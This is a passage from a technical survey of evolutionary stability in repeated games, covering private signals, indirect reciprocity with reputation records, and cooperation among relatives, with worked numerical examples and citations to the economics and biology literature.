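| Games that have a strict symmetric equilibrium however one narrows the players' options, including the prisoner's dilemma | weakly stable |

The definition of an ESS here treats two strategies as the same if they differ only in what a player does after departing from its own plan. Players in this model misread actions but always take the action they intend, so these differences never affect play.

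The first result relies on Ely and colleagues' observation that, in a belief-free equilibrium, the set of optimal actions in a given round is the same after every history. Mutants can therefore choose any action from that set without reducing their payoff against residents. If they play an equilibrium of the one-round game restricted to that set, then by the definition of an equilibrium, a resident cannot do better against a mutant than another mutant does. So condition 2 of the ESS definition fails, unless the residents already play this way, in which case their equilibrium is trivial.

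A tie is still possible, and neutral stability allows it. In his second result, Heller breaks the tie by letting mutants use old signals to coordinate. In the hawk-dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, two players average 1 if they choose opposite actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Suppose a mutant that played dove and saw a hawk is slightly more likely to play dove in some later round, and slightly less likely otherwise. Two mutants rarely both play dove and see a hawk, because that takes two errors. So they choose opposite actions more often than they would by chance, and earn more against each other than residents earn against them.

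Heller considers even neutral stability too demanding for some purposes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each option a third of the time is not neutrally stable when the payoff from a tie exceeds the average payoff from a win and a loss, yet it can describe a population's average behaviour well. He therefore proposes weak stability. An equilibrium lacks this only if a chain of invasions leads from it to an ESS, with each new strategy doing better than the old one at every mix of the two.

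In the prisoner's dilemma, such a chain needs at most two steps:

1. The first mutant defects in every round in which defection is an optimal action, and cooperates in the others. Against residents it loses nothing. Against each other, these mutants do better than a resident would, because a resident sometimes cooperates in rounds when the mutants defect.
2. The mutants now follow a fixed schedule and ignore their signals. Nobody punishes a defection any more, so always defect earns more in every round in which the schedule prescribes cooperation.

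For the simple strategy above, defection is optimal in every round, so the first mutant already plays always defect. The second step ends at an ESS because even suspicious tit for tat no longer ties with always defect. It now sometimes mistakes defection for cooperation and cooperates in response.

Selection favours every step here, whereas the earlier indirect invasions began with a neutral mutant that had to spread by chance. Heller shows that the equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara fail in the same way, because players who are indifferent between grim trigger and always defect can choose to defect. Equilibria also fail if players keep to one action for a whole block of rounds and are indifferent at the start of each block.

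### Small changes in the signals

A strict equilibrium would keep such mutants out, but it can be vulnerable to small changes in what players see. Sugaya and Takahashi (2013), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with private monitoring*, start from games in which both players see the same noisy public signal and ask which equilibria survive if the players instead see slightly different versions of it.

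In one version of win-stay lose-shift, the players cannot see each other's actions. Both instead see a public signal that is good 90 per cent of the time if their actions matched and 10 per cent if they did not. They cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. With the payoffs used here, this strategy is strict if δ is above 0.625.

Now suppose that one player may have seen a different signal from the other, in one round only. At δ = 0.9, a player can expect the following totals:

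| | Partner saw a good signal | Partner saw a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 18.20 | 13.76 |
| Player defects | 17.76 | 16.20 |

Each player wants to match the other. Defecting when the partner cooperates loses 0.44 compared with matching, while cooperating when the partner defects loses 2.44, so defection is safer for a player who is unsure what the partner will do.

The 2010 draft of Sugaya and Takahashi's paper shows how this destroys the equilibrium. Suppose the signal is a reading on a dial, good if it is zero or higher, and each player reads the dial with its own tiny error. The two players nearly always agree. But a player whose reading is barely above zero thinks the partner is about as likely to have seen a negative reading as a positive one. Cooperating is then worth about 15.98 and defecting 16.98, so the player treats the reading as bad. If both players do this,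 the dividing line moves up, and they have the same doubt about readings just above the new line. The line keeps moving, however small the reading errors are, so the new game has no equilibrium close to the original one.

Sugaya and Takahashi prove this for games with two players and two public signals, either of which can follow any actions. If one way of matching is safer than the other, as in the table, no equilibrium based on the public signals survives. For nearly all payoffs, signal probabilities and values of δ, the only strict equilibria of this kind that can survive are those in which players repeat an equilibrium of the one-round game.

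In a belief-free equilibrium, the two rows of such a table are identical, so doubts about the partner's signal don't matter. Sugaya and Takahashi show that belief-free equilibria survive if players are patient enough, signals distinguish actions well enough, and the probabilities of cooperating can be adjusted up or down. A player using the simple strategy above would need to cooperate with probability slightly below 1 after seeing cooperation, to leave room for an upward adjustment.

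The two kinds of robustness therefore conflict. To keep mutants out, a strategy must give a lower payoff to players who depart from it, which usually means that a player's best action depends on what the partner is about to do. With private signals, the player can only guess this. A player who is indifferent between actions does not need to guess, but can also depart from the strategy without a lower payoff. Heller concludes that constant defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands both small changes in the signals and small groups of mutants.

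This conclusion depends on what counts as a small change. Sugaya and Takahashi note that their result is sensitive to whether players may treat a few signals as uninterpretable. They also point out that belief-free equilibria may not survive small random changes in payoffs, since even a slight preference for one action ends a player's indifference.

### Nearly public signals and short memories

George Mailath and Stephen Morris define a small change more narrowly, and many strict equilibria survive under their definition. They require each player to be almost certain, whatever signal that player saw, that the partner saw the same one. This excludes the borderline readings on the dial.

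Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, prove that a strict equilibrium of the game with public signals then remains an equilibrium if behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent signals. They had proved a narrower version in 2002. Strictness matters because a player who strictly prefers an action will still prefer it when slightly unsure what the partner saw. In the table above, a player who has seen a good signal does best to cooperate as long as the chance that the partner saw a bad one is below about 15 per cent. If the player were indifferent when certain of the partner's signal, any doubt could change the best action.

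The memory has to be short because doubts about old signals can grow. Mailath and Morris show this using the running example's payoffs and grim trigger, in which players cooperate until they see a bad signal and then defect forever. Suppose the public signal is good 90 per cent of the time if both players cooperate, 50 per cent if one does and 25 per cent if neither does. With public signals, grim trigger is a strict equilibrium if δ is above 0.59.

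Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the partner saw a different signal. A player sees a bad signal, starts to defect, and then sees a run of good signals. A good signal is twice as likely if the partner is still cooperating, so each one roughly doubles the odds that the partner missed the original bad signal. A partner who missed it will probably have seen the later good signals too, so they have no reason to stop cooperating. After ten good signals in a row, the chance that the partner is still cooperating has risen from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent. At δ = 0.9, returning to cooperation is then worth about 4.4, compared with 2.7 for continuing to defect.

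Such a run of signals is extremely rare, but a mutant that responds to it by returning to cooperation does better than the residents. Making the signals agree more closely only lengthens the run needed. If a good signal is at least as likely when both players defect as when only one does, this problem disappears, although richer private signals can bring it back. Mailath and Morris prove that when private signals are varied enough, a strict equilibrium fails if it uses finitely many states and lets early signals affect behaviour indefinitely.

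Players with limited memory can still cooperate. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* proves that strategies with limited memory and essentially strict incentives can achieve the usual wide range of payoffs when players are patient and see actions perfectly. Mailath and Morris relied on a similar result in 2002 but later acknowledged that the strategies in their proof did not have limited memory. Heller accepts that some equilibria that survive nearly public signals are evolutionarily stable and allow players to cooperate.

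### Signals that rarely agree

Cooperation can be strict even when players' signals differ, as long as each player's signal is informative about what the other saw. *Weakly Belief‐Free Equilibria in Repeated Games With Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2011) relaxes the belief-free condition accordingly. Players need no beliefs about their partner's earlier history, but they must correctly estimate the signal the partner has just received.

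A 2008 draft of Kandori's paper gives an example with R = 6, T = 9, P = 0 and S = −1. Players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. If both have cooperated, there is a one-third chance that both get a good signal and a two-thirds chance that only one does. If only one player has defected, the defector most likely gets a good signal and the victim a bad one. The defector then cooperates in the next round while the victim defects, which compensates the victim.

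When players are very patient, each does best to choose the opposite of what the partner will do. After mutual cooperation, a player with a bad signal knows the partner got a good one and will cooperate, so defecting is best. A player with a good signal thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and cooperating is slightly better. Kandori finds that the prescribed action is always the only best reply if δ is above about 0.9895.

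The strategy is therefore an ESS if we count strategies that differ only after a player's own deviations as the same. It can also invade a population that uses Ely and Välimäki's strategy. Players who use the ESS average about 3.8 per round at δ = 0.99, while players in any belief-free equilibrium of this game average at most 3.4. In a belief-free equilibrium, the victim cannot be compensated when the offender is punished, so each punishment lowers the players' combined payoff.

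The protection can be very weak, however. At δ = 0.99, a player who defects after mutual cooperation and a good signal loses only about 0.001 points in total, while a single round of cooperation gives each player 6 points. The strategy also requires an unusual pattern of signals. If signals are independent, a player who knows what both players did learns nothing more about the partner's signal from their own.

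### Communication and an open question

If players can talk after each round, they can report their private signals to each other and base their later actions on the reports. Heller discusses three such models, by Olivier Compte (1998), Kandori and Matsushima (1998) and Obara (2009). In these models' equilibria, every action is a strict best reply, but players are indifferent between telling the truth and lying because their reports never affect their own payoffs. Mutants who lie therefore earn the same as residents, both against residents and against each other, so these equilibria are neutrally stable but not ESSs.

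In 2017, Heller left open whether any strategy could make cooperation stable when signals are independent and players cannot communicate. All the constructions he examined led only to defection. The answer could matter for competition law, because if no such strategy exists, firms whose private information is only weakly related would need to communicate to sustain a cartel, and a ban on communication would be more effective. Heller suggests looking for an answer in models where players meet strangers and see part of their past behaviour.

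## When is cooperation strict in a population that keeps records?

Cooperation between strangers can be strict if the partner's record changes which action is best for a player. When a record shows only a player's own past actions, strict cooperation is possible only if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. The donation game does not meet this condition, so strict cooperation there needs records that also include information about the player's earlier partners.

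Players in this setting meet a new partner every round. Each player has a record, which gives new partners information about that player's past. A player may help a stranger because later partners will see that it did, which biologists call indirect reciprocity.

### Why image scoring is never strict

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a rule called image scoring. Helping improves a player's image, refusing to help worsens it, and players help only those with a good image. In the simplest version, a player has a good image if it helped in the last round.

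Suppose everyone follows this rule in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each player survives to the next round with probability 0.9. Helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 but gives it a good image, which brings in 3 next round and so is worth 2.7 now. The net gain is the same when the partner has a bad image, because a player's image depends only on its own action. A player therefore does best to help everyone, including the partners it is supposed to refuse.

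If a good image were worth less than 1, a player would do best to help nobody. A player would be willing to help some partners and refuse others only if a good image were worth exactly 1, and it would then be indifferent between helping and refusing either kind of partner. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky point out in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (2020) that image scoring therefore never gives players a strict reason to follow it. Tit for tat fails in a fixed pair for much the same reason, since the partner's response depends only on what the player does now.

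### Standing and the eight stable rules

Robert Sugden's idea of standing, which contrite tit for tat applies within a pair, also works among strangers, because refusing to help harms a player's standing only if the partner is in good standing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls refusing a partner in bad standing justified punishment. With the numbers above, helping a partner in good standing gains 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, and refusing a partner in bad standing saves 1 and loses nothing later, so each action is strictly better than its alternative.

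Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all rules of this kind in which a reputation is either good or bad. In papers published in 2004 and 2006, they found that only eight support an ESS with a high level of cooperation. Researchers call them the "leading eight". In each round of their model, one player is the donor, who may help, and the other is the recipient. Everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. The eight rules have most of their instructions in common:

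| Donor | Recipient | Donor's action | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | help | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | refuse | either | good |
| Bad | Good | help | good | bad |
| Bad | Bad | see below | either | either |

The table leaves three entries open, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. When both players are bad, the donor helps only if helping would restore its reputation and refusing would not.

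The best-known of the eight is stern judging, which emerged in simulations of competing groups by Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006). It gives a good reputation to donors who help good recipients or refuse bad ones, and a bad reputation to donors who refuse good recipients or help bad ones.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derive the exact test for any such rule, however common errors are. For each of the four combinations of reputations, the prescribed action must be strictly better than the alternative. This means that the value of a good reputation, multiplied by how much helping raises the chance of getting one, must be greater than c wherever the rule says to help and less than c wherever it says to refuse.

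Under stern judging, a good reputation is worth b. A player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so a player with a good reputation receives help once, on average, before it next acts as donor and earns a new reputation. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. Stern judging is therefore strict if (1 − 2μ)b > c. In the running example, this holds as long as fewer than a third of assessments are wrong.

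Glynatsi and colleagues also allow for donors who fail to help when they mean to, and for refusals that observers mistake for help. If all three errors occur 1 per cent of the time, b need only be about 4 per cent larger than c.

When errors are very rare, the leading eight are stable whenever b is larger than c. Sixteen further rules are stable if b is more than twice c. Under these sixteen, a bad donor who meets a good recipient regains its good reputation by refusing to help. A player with a bad reputation then misses help worth b but saves c as donor, so a good reputation is worth only b − c, which must be greater than c. Win-stay lose-shift also needs b to be more than twice c in a pair of very patient players.

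Some rules also let donors take a loss to harm a bad recipient. If the harm lowers the recipient's payoff by β, a good reputation can be worth b + β instead of b, which leaves more room for errors. But observers must then think badly of a good donor who only refuses to help a bad recipient, because otherwise nobody would take the loss to harm one.

Players may also be able to learn these rules. Geng and colleagues recently found that players who learn from experience can sustain all eight if they give the future a weight above c/b, which is one third in the running example. In their simulations, players who start by always defecting can reach each of the eight.

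### What the eight rules require people to know

These results assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. A mutant in the model of Glynatsi and colleagues can act differently, but it cannot change how the population assigns reputations. If people form their own opinions from what they see, they may disagree about who is good, and therefore about whether a refusal to cooperate was justified. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) note that such disagreements can make cooperation break down, and explore whether more generous versions of the eight rules would help.

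Even without disagreements, standing requires a lot of information. To judge whether Ann was right to refuse Bob, an observer must know Bob's standing. Bob's standing depends on how he treated Carol and on Carol's standing at the time, which depends on how Carol treated someone else. Unless someone keeps a central register or marks offenders visibly, people are unlikely to know all this. Clark and colleagues therefore ask what a population can achieve if a record depends only on its owner's actions.

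### A model that counts defections

In their model, a very large population plays the prisoner's dilemma. Each player survives to the next round with probability γ, and newborns replace those who die. The survival probability affects incentives in the same way as the continuation probability δ in a two-player repeated game.

Everyone meets a random partner each round, and the two act simultaneously. Each sees only the other's record. The record is a whole number that starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever its owner defects. It also rises with a small probability e when its owner cooperates, because of a mistake in acting or recording.

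A strategy gives an action for every pair of records, the player's own and the partner's. In a steady state, the share of the population with each record stays the same from round to round, although individual records change. Clark and colleagues call an equilibrium strict if the prescribed action is the only best one for every pair of records. This corresponds to strictness at every history when the same two players meet repeatedly.

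It helps to rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 1 + g, and one who cooperates with a defector gets −l:

g = (T − R)/(R − P), l = (P − S)/(R − P).

A player gains g by defecting against a cooperator and l by defecting against a defector. Both are ½ in the running example. With Axelrod's payoffs, g is 1 and l is ½.

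Clark and colleagues concentrate on a tolerant version of grim trigger, which they call GrimK. Players with records below a threshold K are "cooperators" and the rest are "defectors". Two cooperators cooperate when they meet, and in every other match both players defect. A cooperator's record rises by 1 when it defects against a defector, even though the strategy requires it to defect, because records of this kind do not distinguish justified defections from others.

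### Two limits on the share of cooperators

Let μ now be the share of cooperators in the steady state. Two conditions determine which values of μ are possible in a strict equilibrium.

For cooperation to be strict, players must prefer cooperating with cooperators to defecting against them. The temptation to defect is greatest for a player with a clean record, because that record is furthest from the threshold.

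1. A player earns 1 if it and its partner are both cooperators, and 0 otherwise. The average payoff in the population is therefore μ², and a newborn can expect the same average over its life.
2. If its record always stayed clean, a player would average μ. A clean record gets its first mark with probability 1 − (1 − e)μ in each round. If that mark costs the player d in later payoffs, the average falls to μ − [1 − (1 − e)μ]d.
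3. This must equal μ², so d = μ(1 − μ)/[1 − (1 − e)μ].
4. Cooperating avoids the mark with probability 1 − e, so it is strictly better than defecting if (1 − e)d is greater than g.

Because (1 − e)d is always less than μ, cooperation requires μ to be greater than g. A good record is worth less when there are more defectors, and when μ is below g, it is worth too little to prevent defection.

Players must also want to defect against defectors. A player with record K − 1 is most tempted to cooperate instead, because one more mark will make that player a defector.

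1. This player earns μ per round on average until the next mark, and 0 from then on. It survives a round with its record unchanged with probability γ(1 − e)μ. Its expected total is therefore μ/[1 − γ(1 − e)μ].
2. If it cooperates with a defector, it loses l now and saves its record with probability 1 − e. This is worth γ(1 − e)μ/[1 − γ(1 − e)μ] in later rounds.
3. Defecting is strictly better if that amount is less than l, or equivalently if γ(1 − e)μ is less than l/(1 + l).

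When lives are long and errors are rare, μ cannot exceed l/(1 + l). If good records are too valuable, players protect them by cooperating with defectors, so a bad record no longer reliably brings punishment.

If S in the running example falls from −1 to −5, a player loses much more by cooperating with a defector. Then g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, so the share of cooperators must lie between 50 per cent and 2.5/3.5, or about 71 per cent. Even at the upper limit, only about half of all meetings end in mutual cooperation, because both players must have good records.

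The two limits are compatible only if g is below l/(1 + l). Clark and colleagues prove that GrimK can then achieve any share between them if lives are long enough, errors are rare enough and K is well chosen. More complicated trigger strategies do no better. If g is above l/(1 + l), no trigger strategy can sustain cooperation in the limit of long lives and rare errors.

### Why the donation game rules it out

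In the donation game g equals l, which is always larger than l/(1 + l). GrimK therefore fails, and so does every other strategy that relies only on a player's own past actions. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, give a short proof:

1. Suppose two players with the same record meet. A strict strategy never randomises, so both take the same action.
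2. If they cooperate, cooperating must be the only best reply to a cooperator for a player with that record. In the donation game, defecting saves the same cost against any partner and has the same effect on the record. Cooperating must therefore be the only best reply to a defector too, and a player with that record cooperates with everyone.
3. If they defect, the same reasoning shows that a player with that record defects against everyone.
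4. Nobody's action then depends on the partner's record. A player's own record has no effect on how others treat it, so it does best to defect in every round.

Always defect is thus the only strict equilibrium. The same is true if g is greater than l, as with Axelrod's payoffs. Two players who stay together avoid the problem because their state can depend on both players' actions, as in win-stay lose-shift.

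Strict cooperation with these simple records requires g to be less than l, so that a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner cooperates too. Clark and colleagues give the example of mobbing a predator, which is much less dangerous for an animal when others join in. They call the donation game a "knife-edge case" and warn that much research on indirect reciprocity has studied only this game.

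According to *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019), strict cooperation in this setting also requires that players cannot erase their records and start again.

### When mutants change everyone's records

Clark and colleagues cite Maynard Smith and Weibull for the result that a strict equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, but they limit it to ordinary games, where each strategy's payoff against each other strategy is fixed. Here a strategy's payoff also depends on how many players have good records, and mutants affect that number. For instance, if a few players always defect, their records turn bad, and residents who then meet them must defect too. This worsens the residents' own records, so other residents start defecting against them.

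Clark and colleagues therefore use a separate test. They call a GrimK equilibrium "steady-state robust to mutants" if two things hold whenever a small enough share of players uses a different threshold:

- there is a steady state in which the share of cooperators among the residents is close to its original value;
- in that steady state, following GrimK is still strictly optimal.

They prove that if g is below l/(1 + l), some GrimK equilibria pass this test and come arbitrarily close to the maximum share of cooperators. The test covers mutants that always defect, since their threshold is 0. It does not cover mutants that use records in other ways, or several kinds of mutants at once. The share of mutants that residents can tolerate may also depend on the mutants' threshold.

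The test requires a suitable steady state to exist, but does not require the population to return to it. Clark and colleagues separately study whether it does when everyone plays GrimK. Better records today lead to better records tomorrow, because players with better records cooperate more and their partners cooperate more with them. The population therefore converges to the steady state with the most cooperators if everyone starts with a clean record, and to the one with the fewest if everyone starts with a bad record.

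In their numerical examples, with γ = 0.8 and e = 0.02, the starting point can matter a great deal. With K = 1, there is a single steady state, in which 24.8 per cent of players are cooperators. With K = 2, there are three, with 64.7, 91.8 and 98.6 per cent cooperators. A population that starts with clean records ends up at 98.6 per cent, and one that starts with bad records ends up at 64.7 per cent.

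A strict equilibrium can be one of the intermediate steady states, which a population leaves after a small disturbance. Take g = 0.5 and l = 2.5 again, with γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and K = 37. The formulas of Clark and colleagues give three steady states:

| Share of cooperators | Is GrimK a strict equilibrium? | After a small change in records |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | yes | the population returns |
| 71% | yes | the population moves away |
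| almost 100% | no | the population returns |

When the share of cooperators is just above 71 per cent, they meet fewer defectors and so collect fewer marks, which raises the share further. Just below 71 per cent, the reverse happens, and the share falls to 58 per cent. In the steady state with almost 100 per cent cooperators, few players ever get near the threshold, so those with clean records can safely defect and GrimK is no longer an equilibrium. With K = 38, this is the only steady state.

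When lives are long and errors rare, the same instability affects every GrimK equilibrium with a fixed share of cooperators between 63 and 100 per cent. In this example, incentives allow a share of up to 71 per cent, but a population is therefore unlikely to stay at that limit. Such an equilibrium can still pass the test for mutants, which requires only that a nearby steady state exists.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) also reports a simulated invasion. The residents used K = 5, and about 90 per cent of them were cooperators. The parameters were γ = 0.9, e = 0.1, g = 0.4 and l = 2.8. Mutants with K = 1 and clean records made up 5 per cent of the population at the start. Each strategy's share of newborns was proportional to its share of the population multiplied by its average payoff.

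Although GrimK was strict for every pair of records, the mutants at first earned more than the residents by defecting against cooperators who still saw the mutants' records as good. But those records soon became bad, the mutants' payoffs fell, and they died out. Strictness depends on payoffs over the rest of a player's life, so mutants can still do better for a few rounds. Mutants with K = 9 never did better than the residents, and residents with K = 8 also recovered from invasions by mutants with K = 3 and K = 13.

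None of this explains how cooperation could begin. Always defect is a strict equilibrium for any payoffs in the model, and Clark and colleagues also describe it as an ESS. They suggest that random mutations might move a population from always defect to GrimK, but they do not analyse the process.

### Records that include the partner's action

A little more information makes strict cooperation possible in the donation game. Clark and colleagues (2021) study what they call second-order records, which show what a player did and what its partner did to it in each past meeting. First-order records show only the player's own actions. Airbnb comes close to providing second-order information because users can look up the feedback that someone left about earlier partners, while eBay users can see only how others rated that person.

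Players can now use a form of grim trigger that excuses justified defections. A player is in good standing if each of its past meetings ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two players in good standing cooperate, and in every other meeting both players defect.

With b = 3, c = 1 and a survival probability of 0.9, a player who defects against a partner in good standing gains 1 but loses 18 in later rounds if nearly everyone is in good standing. A player who cooperates with a partner in bad standing loses 1 and also falls into bad standing. It is therefore strictly best to cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against those in bad standing.

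Players don't need to know the standing of a partner's earlier partners, because when players follow the strategy, a partner's defection already shows that one of the two was in bad standing. Clark and colleagues prove that such records can support almost full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma when lives are long and errors are rare. More generally, the records can support any action that gives players more than the lowest payoff others could hold them to.

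If players live long, almost all of them would eventually suffer an error and fall into bad standing permanently. Clark and colleagues solve this problem by interleaving N games, so that an error affects a player only in every Nth round. Bhaskar and Obara use a similar method for pairs with private signals.

### Full cooperation with first-order records

The same device removes the 71 per cent limit for first-order records. With γ = 0.99 and 90 interleaved games, a player survives to the next round of the same game with probability 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.40. It can therefore expect 0.68 later meetings in that game. Suppose players use grim trigger within each game and nearly everyone has a good record. With mutual cooperation again worth 1 and with g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the number 0.68 must pass three tests:

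- It must be above g. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 0.5 and loses 0.68.
- It must be below l. A player who cooperates with a defector to protect its record loses 2.5 and saves at most 0.68.
- It must be below 1. Every cooperator who meets a player with a bad record has to defect and gets a bad record too. Each bad record therefore produces 0.68 new ones on average, so the damage from an error dies out.

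If the record system wrongly counts one act of cooperation in 1,000 as a defection, about 0.2 per cent of players in each game have bad records. As the error rate falls towards zero, the population approaches full cooperation.

A suitable number of interleaved games exists whenever g is less than both l and 1. If g is 1 or more, a punishment severe enough to deter defection makes bad records spread faster than they disappear. Clark and colleagues show that cooperation can then be strict only if l exceeds g + g². The lower bound on l therefore jumps from 1 to 2 when g reaches 1.

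In this harder case, some players, whom Clark and colleagues call "supercooperators", must cooperate even with partners who will defect against them. In each game, players defect from birth until they have a certain number of marks, then cooperate only with those who will cooperate with them. When one more mark would make them permanent defectors, they cooperate with everyone. They accept exploitation to protect their records, so fewer players become permanent defectors.

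These results for first-order records assume that two partners never settle on an outcome if another equilibrium of their meeting would be better for both. Under that assumption, always defect is the only strict equilibrium when the payoffs don't meet the conditions and the records contain errors. Without errors, grim trigger can also be an equilibrium for some of these payoffs, as long as nobody has ever defected.

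First-order records can also be enough if either player has another way to punish, such as walking away, which leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. Nobody gains by walking away from a cooperator, so records don't have to distinguish justified exits from unjustified ones. Players can walk away from anyone who has defected, and cooperation is strict if walking away is also the only best reply to a partner who walks away.

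### Complete histories and committed defectors

Two earlier papers reached more favourable conclusions about first-order information under different assumptions. Satoru Takahashi (2010) let players see everything their partner had done, but nothing about the partner's earlier partners. He found that cooperation can be a strict equilibrium whenever g is less than l. His players make no mistakes, no newborns enter, and everyone can coordinate by a common calendar. Clark and colleagues need stronger conditions because their players must keep enough good records in circulation despite errors.

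In Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin's (2018) model, players see only a sample of their partner's past actions. The players are infinitely patient and use rules that do not change over time. A small share of the population always defects, whatever it earns.

A 2020 draft of *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* by Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky explains that these committed players make a partner's past actions a noisy signal of what the partner will do now. A partner seen defecting is more likely to be a committed defector, and when g is less than l, defecting is more attractive against someone who will defect. Players therefore have a reason to treat partners differently, which they lacked under image scoring.

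Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium allows almost full cooperation and is stable, but it is not strict because players sometimes randomise. If players across the population defected more often, their partners would see more defections in their samples and punish them more, which would lower the payoff from defecting. The equilibrium can therefore recover from a disturbance, like the hawk-dove mixture, even though a single player loses nothing by changing how often it takes each action.

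## What does strictness mean among relatives, neighbours and different classes?

Relatives and neighbours often share a strategy, so mutants meet each other even when they are rare. Mutants can then invade a strict equilibrium, and a strategy can be stable without being an equilibrium. The useful test is still whether a strategy is the only best reply to itself, but the test must include a mutant's payoff against other mutants. If individuals also differ in age, size or condition, the strategy must pass this test in every such state, with payoffs measured as expected numbers of future offspring.

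### Mutants that meet each other from the start

In a population that mixes at random, mutants with a 1 per cent share meet each other in 1 per cent of their meetings. Suppose instead that a player's partner is a copy of itself with probability r, which measures assortment, and otherwise a random member of the population. If r = 1/2, the same mutants meet each other in 50.5 per cent of their meetings, while residents meet a mutant in 0.5 per cent of theirs.

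As the mutants become rarer, the residents' average approaches u(x, x), but the mutants still meet each other with probability r. The resident strategy x therefore keeps out a rare mutant y if

u(x, x) > (1 − r) u(y, x) + r u(y, y).

Defection is a strict Nash equilibrium in a single round of the donation game. But with r = 1/2, a rare cooperator earns ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5, while the defectors around it earn 0. In general, a rare cooperator earns 3r − 1, so cooperation spreads if r is above c/b, which is one third here. This condition is Hamilton's rule.

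Strictness isn't necessary for stability either. In a population of cooperators with r = 1/2, a rare defector earns ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, less than the residents' 2. Cooperation is stable here even though any single player would gain by defecting.

Repetition greatly reduces the assortment required. At δ = 0.9, a rare tit-for-tat player among constant defectors earns −(1 − r) + 20r, which is positive once r exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Tit-for-tat can then invade, even though always defect is strict at every history. This threshold is slightly below the invasion barrier of 1/18 in a well-mixed population because defectors there also gain from meeting the mutants, whereas defectors hardly ever meet a mutant when mutants are rare.

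One can rewrite the condition using L, the mutant's loss against a resident, and D, the amount by which two mutants earn more than two residents. A strategy keeps the mutant out if

(1 − r)L > rD.

A strict strategy is therefore safe at any r below 1 if no two identical mutants could earn more than two residents do. Inefficient strategies are vulnerable, and grim trigger becomes inefficient after a mistake, when its players earn nothing. Suppose both players defect by mistake in the first round. A forgiving mutant that then starts afresh loses 1 against a resident from then on and earns 20 against its own kind, so the threshold for r is again 1/21. With win-stay lose-shift, a mutant that skips the single round of punishment loses 2.8 against a resident, and two such mutants earn only 2 more than two residents. They can invade only if r is above 7/12, which is higher than the assortment between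 siblings.

*Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem* (André, 2023) describes the selection caused by mutants meeting each other as weak, because it is proportional to how common they are. That is true in a well-mixed population, but with assortment even the rarest mutants meet each other often enough for this selection to matter.

### From Hamilton to a new best-reply test

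A rare gene in a child comes from one of its parents, and each sibling has an even chance of inheriting it too, so r = 1/2 for siblings. The same arithmetic applies to habits that children learn from their parents. Neighbours may also share habits for reasons other than kinship.

In 1979, Alan Grafen analysed the hawk-dove game between relatives, and W. G. S. Hines and John Maynard Smith studied stability in games between relatives more generally. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, state a condition that agrees with the 1979 analysis. If r does not depend on how common the mutants are, x is evolutionarily stable exactly when two things hold for every other strategy y:

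1. u(x, x) ≥ (1 − r) u(y, x) + r u(y, y);
2. if the two sides are equal, then u(x, y) + u(y, x) > u(x, x) + u(y, y).

When r = 0, these are the two conditions of Maynard Smith and Price. If there is a tie, the second condition now requires that a resident and a mutant who meet earn more in total than the sum of what a resident earns against another resident and what a mutant earns against another mutant.

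In the hawk-dove game, the stable probability of playing hawk is V/C multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 + r). With V = 2 and C = 4, it falls from 1/2 among strangers to 1/6 among siblings. Among siblings, a rare mutant that plays hawk with probability p earns (p − 1/6)² less than the residents, so every other mixture does strictly worse. A randomised strategy can never be strict in the ordinary sense, but this one is the only best reply under the new test. It isn't an ordinary Nash equilibrium either, because a player who always played hawk against these residents would earn 1.5, while the residents earn 0.94 against each other.

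The outcome also depends on whether individuals randomise or the population contains different pure types. If each sibling had to be either a hawk or a dove for life, the hawks would die out. A rare hawk among doves earns 0.5, because half its partners are hawks too, while the doves earn 1. But a rare mutant that fights at random in one meeting out of six would earn 1.06 and invade the doves. It does better than the hawk because two siblings who randomise independently seldom fight at the same time, whereas two hawk siblings always do.

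Alger and Weibull mainly study the evolution of preferences. Their players choose strategies rationally according to what they care about, do not know what their partners care about, and reproduce according to the payoffs that result. Alger and Weibull define *homo moralis* as someone who maximises a weighted average of two quantities. One is the player's own payoff, and the other is the payoff the player would get if the partner also chose the player's strategy. The weight on the second is the degree of morality. If it equals r, the player maximises

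(1 − r) u(y, x) + r u(y, y),

which is exactly what a rare mutant earns. Residents with these preferences already choose the strategy that would serve a mutant best, so a mutant can at most match them.

Their theorem applies when each strategy that such residents might settle on is the only best reply to itself by this measure. The residents' preferences are then stable against all rare mutant types that would behave differently. When strategies themselves evolve, x is stable if it is its own only best reply under the formula, and unstable if it is not a best reply to itself. If x ties with another strategy as a best reply to x, its stability depends on condition 2. Strictness is therefore still sufficient for stability, but it must hold in a game with altered payoffs.

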